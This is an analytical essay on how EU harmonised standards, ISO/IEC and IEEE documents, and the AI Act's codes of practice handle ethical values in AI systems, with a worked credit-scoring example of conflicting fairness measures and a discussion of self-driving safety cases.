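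The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that this oversight was too weak. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that standards get a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, but suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent. Her finding weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committees, but it does not settle the democratic objection, because an official who checks a draft against the word "acceptable" still has to decide what is acceptable.

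The AI Act allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if harmonised standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, but in February 2026 it had no plans to. Industry finds consensus standards credible partly because politicians did not write them. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that the EU has robust ways to intervene in standard-setting, but that using them might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

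### Ethics as a substitute for law

The complaint about too little power grew out of arguments over company ethics codes and boards. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". In his account, policymakers felt they had to do something about technology, and ethics was easier than law. He described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company was acting. She blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

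Wagner argues that people can sue a company for violating their legal rights, but not for breaching ethics guidelines. Governments may threaten to legislate if voluntary guidelines fail, but firms would have to break the guidelines often and publicly before the threat became real. Until then, a firm can point to the guidelines as evidence of good conduct. Wagner was partly criticizing the Commission, which in 2018 was preparing AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented.

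People call the use of ethics as cover "ethics washing". Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that it is on the rise and that ethics has been "weaponized" in support of deregulation. But Bietti also criticises dismissing all ethical work as a façade, because moral philosophy is a way of questioning any practice, including self-regulation. By that argument, the misuse of an ethics standard is not evidence against trying to reason about values in engineering.

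The theory behind the charge predates AI ethics. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures in organisations reflect what the surrounding society expects more than what the work requires. They called these expectations "myths". An organisation that conforms to them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. To protect that legitimacy, it loosens internal control, and its formal structure and daily activity diverge, which sociologists call decoupling. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a software firm may set up an ethics board because its customers have come to expect one. Much of the board's benefit to the firm comes from announcing it, whatever the engineers do afterwards.

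Wagner offers six criteria for telling serious ("thick") ethical frameworks from thin ones. He was not writing about engineering standards, but the criteria can be applied to IEEE 7000. He asks for early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, transparent decisions, a justified choice of values, no substitution of ethics for rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict. IEEE 7000 does well on participation and on recording why management ranked one value above another. It also has the team check its priorities against the law. It does worse on oversight and transparency, because a company can complete the process without an outside inspector and keep the Value Register private.

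Supporters of voluntary documents reply that a shared vocabulary can make later law possible. The best example is the guidelines that Wagner criticised, which an expert group published in 2019. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it stated that these guidelines had inspired the Act's essential requirements. This is good evidence that ethics documents do not always keep binding law away, but it cannot show whether the law would have come sooner, or been stricter, without them.

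### Testing the charge

Legitimation means making a product or practice appear acceptable, whether or not it has changed. A firm that has improved its product deserves to look better, so legitimation alone is not grounds for criticism. The claim that a standard serves as cover needs evidence both that the standard makes a practice appear acceptable and that the practice has not changed. Critics such as Wagner also claim that the voluntary document replaces binding rules, which requires separate evidence.

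| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard improves the adopter's image | Buyers, regulators or the public trust adopters more and give the standard as a reason | They ignore it |
| Practice stays the same | Adopters' designs, error rates and cancelled projects look like those of similar firms that did not adopt | Adopters drop features, delay launches or turn down contracts because of what the process found |
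| The standard displaces binding rules | Legislators abandon or weaken a duty and cite the standard | Legislators turn the standard's terms into duties |

Some evidence that critics and supporters cite proves little. A firm that advertises its certificate may have earned it. New paperwork doesn't show that the firm changed anything else. A firm that changes nothing may already have met the standard, which would make the standard redundant for that firm but not a cover. The strongest evidence against the charge that standards serve as cover would be a firm making a costly decision when no customer or regulator would have noticed if it had decided otherwise.

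The answer probably varies. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry as well as activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

Ordinary products provide some evidence for the first claim. Manufacturers put the CE mark on goods to declare that the goods comply with EU law, but the mark does not mean that any government agency has approved them. Gornet and Maxwell cite research showing that consumers often take it for a guarantee of quality, and note that seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors carried it. They reasonably predict that people will read a CE mark on an AI system as a sign that the system respects fundamental rights.

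### Whether a standard can be both law and empty

Gornet and Maxwell make versions of both complaints, that standards bodies lack authority over values and that their standards serve as cover, as do many critics in conversation with each other. This is defensible if the complaints apply to different kinds of standard. Applied to the same standard, they seem to contradict each other, because a standard that determines how much bias the public has to accept is more than cover, and if a standard changes nothing, it hardly matters that nobody elected its drafters.

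The objection that standards bodies lack authority over values applies to harmonised performance standards. Suppose JTC 21 set a maximum gap of five percentage points between groups in the error rate of hiring software, and the Commission cited the standard. Authorities would then presume that a system with a gap of four points met the AI Act's corresponding requirement, and the applicants it wrongly rejected would bear the consequences of a committee's decision. As of February 2026, the Commission had cited no harmonised standard for the Act, so this concern is mostly about the future.

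Firms can ignore IEEE 7000 and BS 8611, and following them creates no presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. Nor does ISO/IEC 42001 certification, though a certificate may impress customers. For these standards, the criticism worth testing is that they serve as cover.

A harmonised process standard might tell providers to define an acceptable level of risk, write it down and monitor it. A provider could choose a lax level, follow every step and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. The standard would then have the force of law but almost no moral content. The committee would have passed a decision from parliament on to the company, which is Galvagna's regulatory gap in its worst form. Authorities could still try to show that the product violates the law, but the presumption would put them at a disadvantage.

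It is also hard to fix one fault without worsening the other. If drafters take Gornet and Maxwell's advice and leave out thresholds, the standard intrudes less on politics but sets weaker requirements for the product. Gornet and Maxwell themselves warn that manufacturers will report whichever fairness measure makes their system look good. A standard that defines ten measures and selects none would make this easy, unless it also required providers to publish all ten results. Even then, the results would protect nobody until a regulator or judge decided which were unacceptable.

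## The view that standards constrain only when law or buyers enforce them

Firms follow many engineering standards without outside pressure, because a phone that cannot connect to other people's Wi-Fi routers or a bolt that fits no nut will not sell. Ignoring an ethical standard carries no such built-in penalty. Software that ranks older job applicants unfairly runs as smoothly as software that ranks them fairly, and the customer is the employer, not the applicant.

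People who hold the third view conclude that a firm will follow a costly ethical standard only if someone makes ignoring it more expensive. A buyer can do this by refusing a product that does not meet the standard named in the contract, and governments could do the same on a larger scale. But a buyer protects other people only if it cares about them and checks what it receives. The stronger version therefore relies on law. Under "co-regulation", a legislature sets the aim, a standards body writes the technical detail, and a public authority enforces the rules.

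The case for co-regulation is that each party does what the others cannot. Legislators have a mandate to decide what the public should be protected from, engineers know how to test a neural network, and regulators can inspect products and impose fines. Co-regulation is also meant to answer both complaints against standards bodies, because elected institutions choose the aims and firms that miss them face penalties. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to apply this approach to AI.

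### From request to presumption

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, as EU product laws have done since the "New Approach" of 1985.

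A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023, more than a year before legislators adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and both bodies accepted. That request was based on a proposal that legislators were still changing, so the Commission replaced it in June 2025 with one based on the final law.

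The joint committee JTC 21 writes the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers there, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and warn the drafters about problems, but do not draft or vote. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission uses a checklist of quality criteria to compare it with the Act and the request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which legal requirement.

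Citation creates the presumption of conformity. An authority might doubt, for example, that a recruiter can really overrule a CV-sorting program. A provider that has followed no standard must itself show that the design satisfies the Act, but if the provider has followed a cited standard on human oversight, the authority must show that the design falls short. The presumption covers only the requirements listed in the annex, so a standard on oversight would not help the provider in a dispute about biased data.

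The Parliament or a member state can formally object to a bad standard, and the Commission can adopt its own common specifications when a standard is bad or missing. The permitted grounds for doing so include a missed deadline. Common specifications bind more tightly than a standard because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### Where makers assess themselves

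How much a provider gains by following a standard depends on what it sells.

| System | Who checks it before sale | What harmonised standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, lending or scoring exams | The provider | The provider gains the presumption, but may assess itself with or without standards |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or an outside body | The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the standards or common specifications |
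| AI safety components in regulated products, such as toys or lifts | Whoever the law on that product names | If that law lets makers who apply standards assess themselves, they must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements |

The last row comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer does not have to hire an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI.

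If the enforcement view is right, makers of biometric systems and regulated products should have the strongest reason to follow standards, because ignoring them can mean paying for an outside assessment. A seller of hiring software has less to lose, since nobody outside the firm inspects the program before sale whether or not the firm follows the standards. The pressure has to come from national authorities that investigate afterwards and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

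In biometrics, the arrangement rewards firms for following a standard by letting them skip an independent check. That is reasonable if the standard is demanding and firms apply it honestly, but an outside assessor is the person most likely to notice when they do not.

### Two rulings on private texts

An Irish construction dispute made the legal status of harmonised standards clearer. James Elliott Construction, a builder, sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, after stone under a new youth centre in Dublin swelled and damaged the building. A harmonised standard covered such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a text written by a private body.

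In 2016 the Court answered that it could. Private experts had drafted the standard, but the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and the standard's citation in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. The standard was therefore part of EU law. The Court added that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

Under the ruling, the presumption of conformity also did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough under ordinary sales law. By the same reasoning, a provider whose hiring software meets every harmonised standard could be in a strong position against a regulator and still lose a contract case against a dissatisfied employer.

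The Commission tightened its procedures after the judgment. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials who check standards, and moved citations from the notices series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. Even so, it told campaigners in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the technical content of AI standards. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho (2025) opened her inquiry that September and asked how this position fitted with the judgment. The Commission replied that it accepts responsibility for monitoring the work and deciding whether to endorse the result.

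The other case concerned who may read these texts. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including the one on children's chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice overruled both in March 2024, reasoning that people must be able to find out what the law is and that this outweighed the commercial interest in selling the texts.

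The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling gives nobody a right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but on the Commission's reading they otherwise have no right of access until the drafters have made their choices. This is a serious gap for a standard on bias, where the options the drafters rejected may matter as much as the one they chose.

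### Missed deadlines and one citation

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to adopt the AI standards by April 2025 and missed that date. The replacement request gave them until August 2026, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides that JTC 21 prepared for national officials. The high-risk duties were due to start that same month, so standards delivered at the deadline would have left the Commission no time to assess them and firms no time to apply them before the duties began.

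The committee said the work was delayed because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. CEN and CENELEC shortened administrative steps and added resources. A later attempt to speed up the drafting caused a dispute among the participants.

One of the requested standards was ready by the August deadline. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, a purpose for which the Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision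 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, almost three and a half years after the original request, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. JTC 21's slides list the main ones as a framework for trustworthy AI and standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Further documents cover datasets, bias and computer vision.

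EN 18286 is a management-system standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The European consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped draft the standard, expects it to do more than that. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and points out that the standard also covers risk management, human oversight and data quality.

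ANEC may be right that a well-organised provider makes fewer harmful mistakes, but the legal benefit of following EN 18286 is narrower than the list of topics suggests. The provider can presume that its quality management meets the Act, but not that its CV-sorting program is accurate enough or treats applicants fairly, because those duties come from other articles, for which no cited standard existed in October 2026. Toy makers also cannot yet use the route in the table above that avoids an outside assessor, because it requires them to apply standards or common specifications for all the technical requirements, and these do not yet exist.

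EN 18286 will also be a fair test of the enforcement view. Until the high-risk duties begin, adopting it is as voluntary as adopting ISO/IEC 42001. If most firms adopt it only as the legal deadline approaches, the law will be the likely cause. Wide adoption well before the deadline would suggest that firms were responding to customers or protecting their reputations, though some would be preparing early for the law.

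### The law that waited for its standards

The law is supposed to give standards their force, but it can also depend on them. In 2026 the European Union delayed its duties for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were late. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, compliance without the standards was proving a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

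The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have made the dependence explicit by tying the start of the duties to a Commission decision that standards or other support were available, with the new dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead. If JTC 21 is late again, the duties will begin anyway, unless legislators vote for another delay.

JTC 21 has no formal power over the timetable of an EU law, and its explanation for the delay is plausible. Even so, the episode sets a troubling precedent. A company that wants more time now knows that a long technical argument in committee may help it get some, even if it loses the argument.

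Some effects of the delay may outlast it. Under the amended Act, a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the starting date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A firm that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could sell that version to private employers for years without complying, while a competitor that launches a month later would have to comply in full. Frequent updates will eventually bring many programs under the law, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems.

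Member states also contributed to the postponement by being slow to set up supervisory authorities and arrangements for outside assessment, and the preamble cites this alongside the late standards. Even if the standards had been complete in April 2025, the original date might still have been missed.

The Commission could also have made the EU less dependent on the committee by starting work on common specifications once CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline. In February 2026 it still planned none and mentioned only possible guidance. Five months later, the preamble to the amending regulation listed the "delayed availability" of common specifications among the reasons for postponing the duties. The shortage therefore resulted partly from the Commission's own decision. The Commission had reasons for caution, but a fallback that the regulator is reluctant to use puts little pressure on a slow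 committee.

Legislators responded to the shortage of standards by requiring the Commission, in the amended AI Act, to request more without undue delay. The new standards are meant to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law on their own product together. They are to build on JTC 21's AI standards, which are not yet finished.

The same regulation shows that legislators can act without a standards body. It bans AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was signed, and no committee had to define the harm first. A general image generator is legal if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against such use, and somebody still has to decide what that means. But Parliament and the member states made the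 moral decision, and it took effect before this technical detail was settled.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. That is less than a third of the time between the first request for AI standards and the citation of EN 18286.

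Signing the code is voluntary. A provider can use the code to show how it complies with the Act, but this does not give it the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards confer. In the amending regulation, the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and drops the Commission's power to give them general validity by a formal legal act. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

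The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, before standards were ready, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models have to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. This counts against the claim that a legal duty on AI cannot work until a standards body supplies the detail, although it is too early to know how well the AI Office will enforce these duties.

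The comparison makes the code look somewhat better than it should. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a single office supervises them, so the companies and the office can settle many questions by talking to each other. A shared technical text is more useful for high-risk systems, because they come from far more providers, many of them small, and authorities in 27 countries have to treat them alike.

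More than 180 organisations had signed another voluntary code, on the Act's transparency rules, by 31 July 2026, two days before those rules began to apply. This fits the view that firms take up voluntary documents when a law is about to take effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because signing takes little effort and there is no comparable code without a law behind it.

A code does not remove the need for detail either. Under the safety part of the general-purpose code, providers must allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". These requirements concern organisation, much like those of a management-system standard. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared,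 the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this one commitment. It includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities, the area most in need of clarification according to its analysis.

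## Whether contested values can become testable requirements

A requirement is testable if independent assessors who check the same product reach the same verdict. Computer scientists have expressed fairness in several formulas that a bank or an employer can calculate from its own records, which makes fairness look like a good candidate for a testable requirement. However, a system that satisfies one formula will usually violate another.

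### One credit program, several verdicts

Suppose a bank uses software to predict which loan applicants would fail to repay, and refuses everyone the software flags. Four quantities describe how the software performs for a group of applicants:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who would default.
- The precision, PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- The miss rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the software fails to flag.
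- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable applicants (those who would repay) whom the software wrongly flags.

The first three determine the fourth. Among N applicants, pN would default, and the software catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every defaulter it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV reliable applicants. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of reliable ones, (1 − p)N, gives:

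FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both of two groups, but half of group A defaults and only a fifth of group B does. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B.

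| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 20% | 5% |

The bank would be right to say that a refusal means the same thing in both groups, since four in five of the people it turns away in each group would have defaulted. A reliable applicant from group A would also be right to answer that the software is four times as likely to refuse her as an equally reliable applicant from group B.

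Adjusting the software doesn't remove the conflict. If the bank refused another 120 reliable applicants from group B, the false positive rates would match at 20 per cent, but only half of the refused applicants in group B would be defaulters. The bank would also harm 120 people without helping anyone. Better predictions for group A could instead bring its false positive rate down to 5 per cent. That would be an improvement, but precision in group A would rise to 94 per cent, so the groups would still differ on one measure.

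The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if the software never flags a reliable applicant. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) argues that a system can satisfy all the measures only in rare and narrow circumstances, and concludes that most systems have to be unfair by at least one standard that legitimately applies to some cases.

Even when a requirement names a measure, whether a system passes can still depend on how the measure's terms are read. The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines "equality of opportunity" as correctly identifying the same share of positive cases in each group. The bank's software passes if "positive" means default, because it catches 80 per cent of defaulters in both groups, but it fails if "positive" means repayment, because it approves 80 per cent of reliable applicants in group A and 95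 per cent in group B.

Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. ISO/IEC warn that a system can treat men and women alike, and each race alike, but still disadvantage a particular combination of sex and race. Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from older men, older women, younger men and younger women. If it approves 80 per cent of older men and younger women, but 20 per cent of older women and younger men, its approval rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each age group.

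Fairness can be tested, because each measure of it gives a clear answer. The dispute is over which answer should count. A standards committee can choose the measure, the groups to compare and the largest permissible gap between them, and any competent assessor can then check the requirement. These choices also determine which applicants bear the software's errors. If the committee does not choose, the maker has to.

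### How the bias standards handle the choice

The published standards leave the choice to the maker. The 2021 report describes four measures of fairness and names two more, but ISO/IEC decline to define fairness itself because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". They give the example of a university that uses AI to award scholarships. An official wants awards spread across regions, while a professor wants a particular student to get one. Redesigning the system may not satisfy both.

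The report suggests that an organisation pick a measure, justify it and set the allowable gap between groups' results, or "delta", before testing. These steps are optional, because the report describes what organisations "can" do. Under its approach, a system would be sufficiently fair if the groups' results differ by no more than a "sufficiently small delta". ISO and IEC's own drafting rules would not allow that phrase in a requirement.

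Three years later, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) turned much of this advice into requirements. Under the final draft, an organisation must set "appropriate tolerances" for correctness before it evaluates a system, and justify them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical. The organisation must compare results across groups and record why it chose its measures. If the system is less accurate for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied.

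A bank that removes gender from its data to avoid discrimination can no longer test whether its software treats women worse. The ISO/IEC draft sensibly addresses this by requiring the organisation to supply group membership separately for quality checks on the training data, if it can identify the group from the data it has.

An assessor can check most of these steps, but they do not determine the result. The bank in the example could set a tolerance of 15 percentage points, cite the cost of bad loans as its reason, and pass with false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent. A rival with a tolerance of five points would fail with the same software. One assessor could object that 15 points is not "appropriate", but another might accept it. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted the text, though Davis and Schmidt point out that it is a technical specification, not a full standard.

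The IEEE took a similar approach in IEEE 7003, its standard on algorithmic bias. IEEE (2025) says the standard contains processes and methodologies, including criteria for selecting validation data and guidelines for stating the limits within which an algorithm is valid. According to the working group's own summary, the standard centres on a "bias profile" and is meant to optimise "productive bias" while reducing harmful bias. The bank might consider its refusal rates productive because they reflect real differences in default, while a refused applicant would consider them harmful.

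In Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, Ansgar Koene, who chaired the working group, says the standard will provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are "developed and applied without issues of negative bias". A process can show that a team looked for bias and what it did about the bias it found, but not that none remains, especially when the team decided what would count as bias.

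The European committee JTC 21 has had trouble with the same choice. James Davenport of the University of Bath convenes the working group responsible for its draft standard on bias, prEN 18283. His outline of the draft, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), had sections on managing, assessing and reducing bias. Next to the heading "Measures of bias" he wrote "help welcomed".

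The group had also left out Article 10(5) of the AI Act entirely. It lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Davenport explained that the provision is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked both earlier work to build on and specific knowledge of the subject. He also asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary".

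In February 2026 the working group was still revising the bias draft and hoped to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which publishes the newsletter, leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The German standards body lists a draft dated November 2026.

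That listing, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), describes the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this could exclude a disparity that the bank accepts in exchange for fewer bad loans. The summary also says the standard applies in the context of the AI Act, which requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, so the drafters probably don't intend such a large gap. Still, it is an odd starting point for a rule meant to protect applicants, who have no say in the specification.

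### The Commission's criteria

The European Commission judges harmonised standards by a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist rules out arbitrary choices and interpretations of the law, and two of its other criteria matter for values. Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

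A rule requiring the bank to set and justify its own tolerance does badly on this checklist, because it leaves room for arbitrary choices and regulates the bank's conduct more than the software. A fixed limit of five percentage points on the gap in false positive rates would do much better, because it concerns the product and two laboratories could test it in the same way. But it would come close to interpreting what the AI Act means by discrimination, which drafters should avoid under the checklist.

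Even with a fixed limit, the standard would have to set a sample size to make the test reproducible. Suppose a laboratory tests the software on 100 reliable applicants from group B and the software wrongly flags five. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so another laboratory could test the same software on another 100 applicants and reach the opposite verdict. Setting a sample size is difficult for small groups.

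Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, suggest a way between the two in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief that gives their own views. They accept that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. They say standards should instead give clear criteria for choosing them and require evidence that the choice is "demonstrably appropriate".

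For fairness, the criteria could take the form of a flowchart, like the one *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) offers for selecting a measure that suits the context. If a standard included such a chart, two assessors who answered its questions the same way would arrive at the same measure, and a bank could no longer simply pick the most flattering one. This is probably the most useful thing a general standard on bias could do. But the people who draw the chart would still be making a moral choice, and selecting a measure does not settle how large a gap is tolerable.

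The European Commission used this checklist to review the drafts in February 2025. It reports problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It has since decided to assess every requested draft before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. More experts would help with sample sizes and test methods, but they couldn't settle whether wrongly refusing someone a loan is worse than granting a loan that isn't repaid.

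### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires. Its reason was that the standard and the Act have "foundational differences" in how they understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

The JRC brief explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If a bank wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, it loses a little interest, which it can earn from someone else, but the applicant may lose a home. A bank could therefore manage every risk to its own objectives very well and still give this harm a low priority.

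The JRC researchers thought a European standard could borrow some clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, as long as it stayed focused on the risks the Act addresses. The draft European replacement, ELOT's *prEN 18286*, refers readers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. CEN and CENELEC have also considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act.

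The draft standard prEN 18286 changed whose risks count, but agreeing on it was not easy. Its public enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed its vote in January 2026. ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent. The project's editor then proposed ways to resolve the comments, and the drafters scheduled a five-day meeting in March to examine requests for reconsideration.

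The Commission's criteria favor requirements on the product, but the Commission departs from them when the law requires procedures. Its own request included a quality management standard, which has to regulate the company because Article 17 does.

### Self-driving vehicles

Cars should be an easier case, because engineers already measure road safety in metres, seconds and crashes per million kilometres. ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on the ethical issues designers should consider when they work out how a fully autonomous vehicle makes decisions, but not on what outcome those decisions should have.

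UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is more demanding. It requires the developer to build a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. For example, the developer might claim that the car can detect pedestrians at night, explain why the claim matters, and support it with test results. Assessors can look for hazards the developer missed or weak evidence. But the standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to argue for its own view of what is safe enough.

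Bisconti and Galisai think that arguments of this kind suit AI because nobody can yet prove that a model is safe by examining its inner workings. They add that assessors will be unable to challenge the reasoning without a common template and vocabulary.

Neither document settles how to divide risk among road users. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, passing close puts the cyclist at risk, and moving further out puts the car's passengers at greater risk from oncoming traffic. An engineer can measure the gap to the centimetre, but the measurement doesn't determine how much risk to the passengers is justified to give the cyclist an extra half-metre.

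A single safety figure can hide the choice. Suppose self-driving cars cut a region's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, with deaths among people in cars falling from 80 to 30 and deaths among cyclists rising from 20 to 30. The total would improve even though cyclists were worse off. The credit example has the same problem, but here the passengers are the manufacturer's customers and the cyclists are not, so the manufacturer is unlikely to make the choice neutrally.

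Some ethical requirements can be tested. The ISO/IEC report on bias mentions a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which is harmless if the car avoids both equally well. But a car that detected wheelchair users later than other pedestrians would be dangerous, and a standard could set a minimum detection distance for every kind of road user. This performance requirement would have moral content, and few people would object to it, because it protects the worst-served group without taking anything from the others.

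### Whether auditing the choice is enough

Supporters of process standards can reply that an assessor does not need an agreed threshold. The organisation chooses a measure and a limit, writes down its reasons and tests the product against them, and an auditor checks that it did so. Bisconti and Galisai describe how this could work. Providers would link each hazard to a control and each control to a test, and supply test environments that outsiders can run. A test would count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even if the system's individual outputs differ. They claim only that this allows people to compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their claims, not that it makes AI safe.

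This reply has some force. A bank that has committed itself to a five-point limit on the gap in false positive rates cannot discover a gap of 15 points and then switch to precision, on which its software looks perfect. If an update widens the gap, the records will show it. A regulator or court that later investigates will find the bank's reasons in writing. Without the standard, the bank might never have compared the groups.

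But this kind of audit is better at detecting that a bank has exceeded its own limit than that the limit is too generous. A bank that sets a generous limit and keeps to it does better in the audit than one that sets a strict limit and narrowly misses it. If banks know this, they have a reason to set generous limits. Two auditors would probably agree on whether a written justification exists, but not on whether it is good enough. An applicant cannot tell from the software's conformity to the standard how likely she is to be wrongly refused.

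Publishing the results would help, but the 2024 specification requires organisations to share differences in accuracy only with "relevant stakeholders", who need not include the public.

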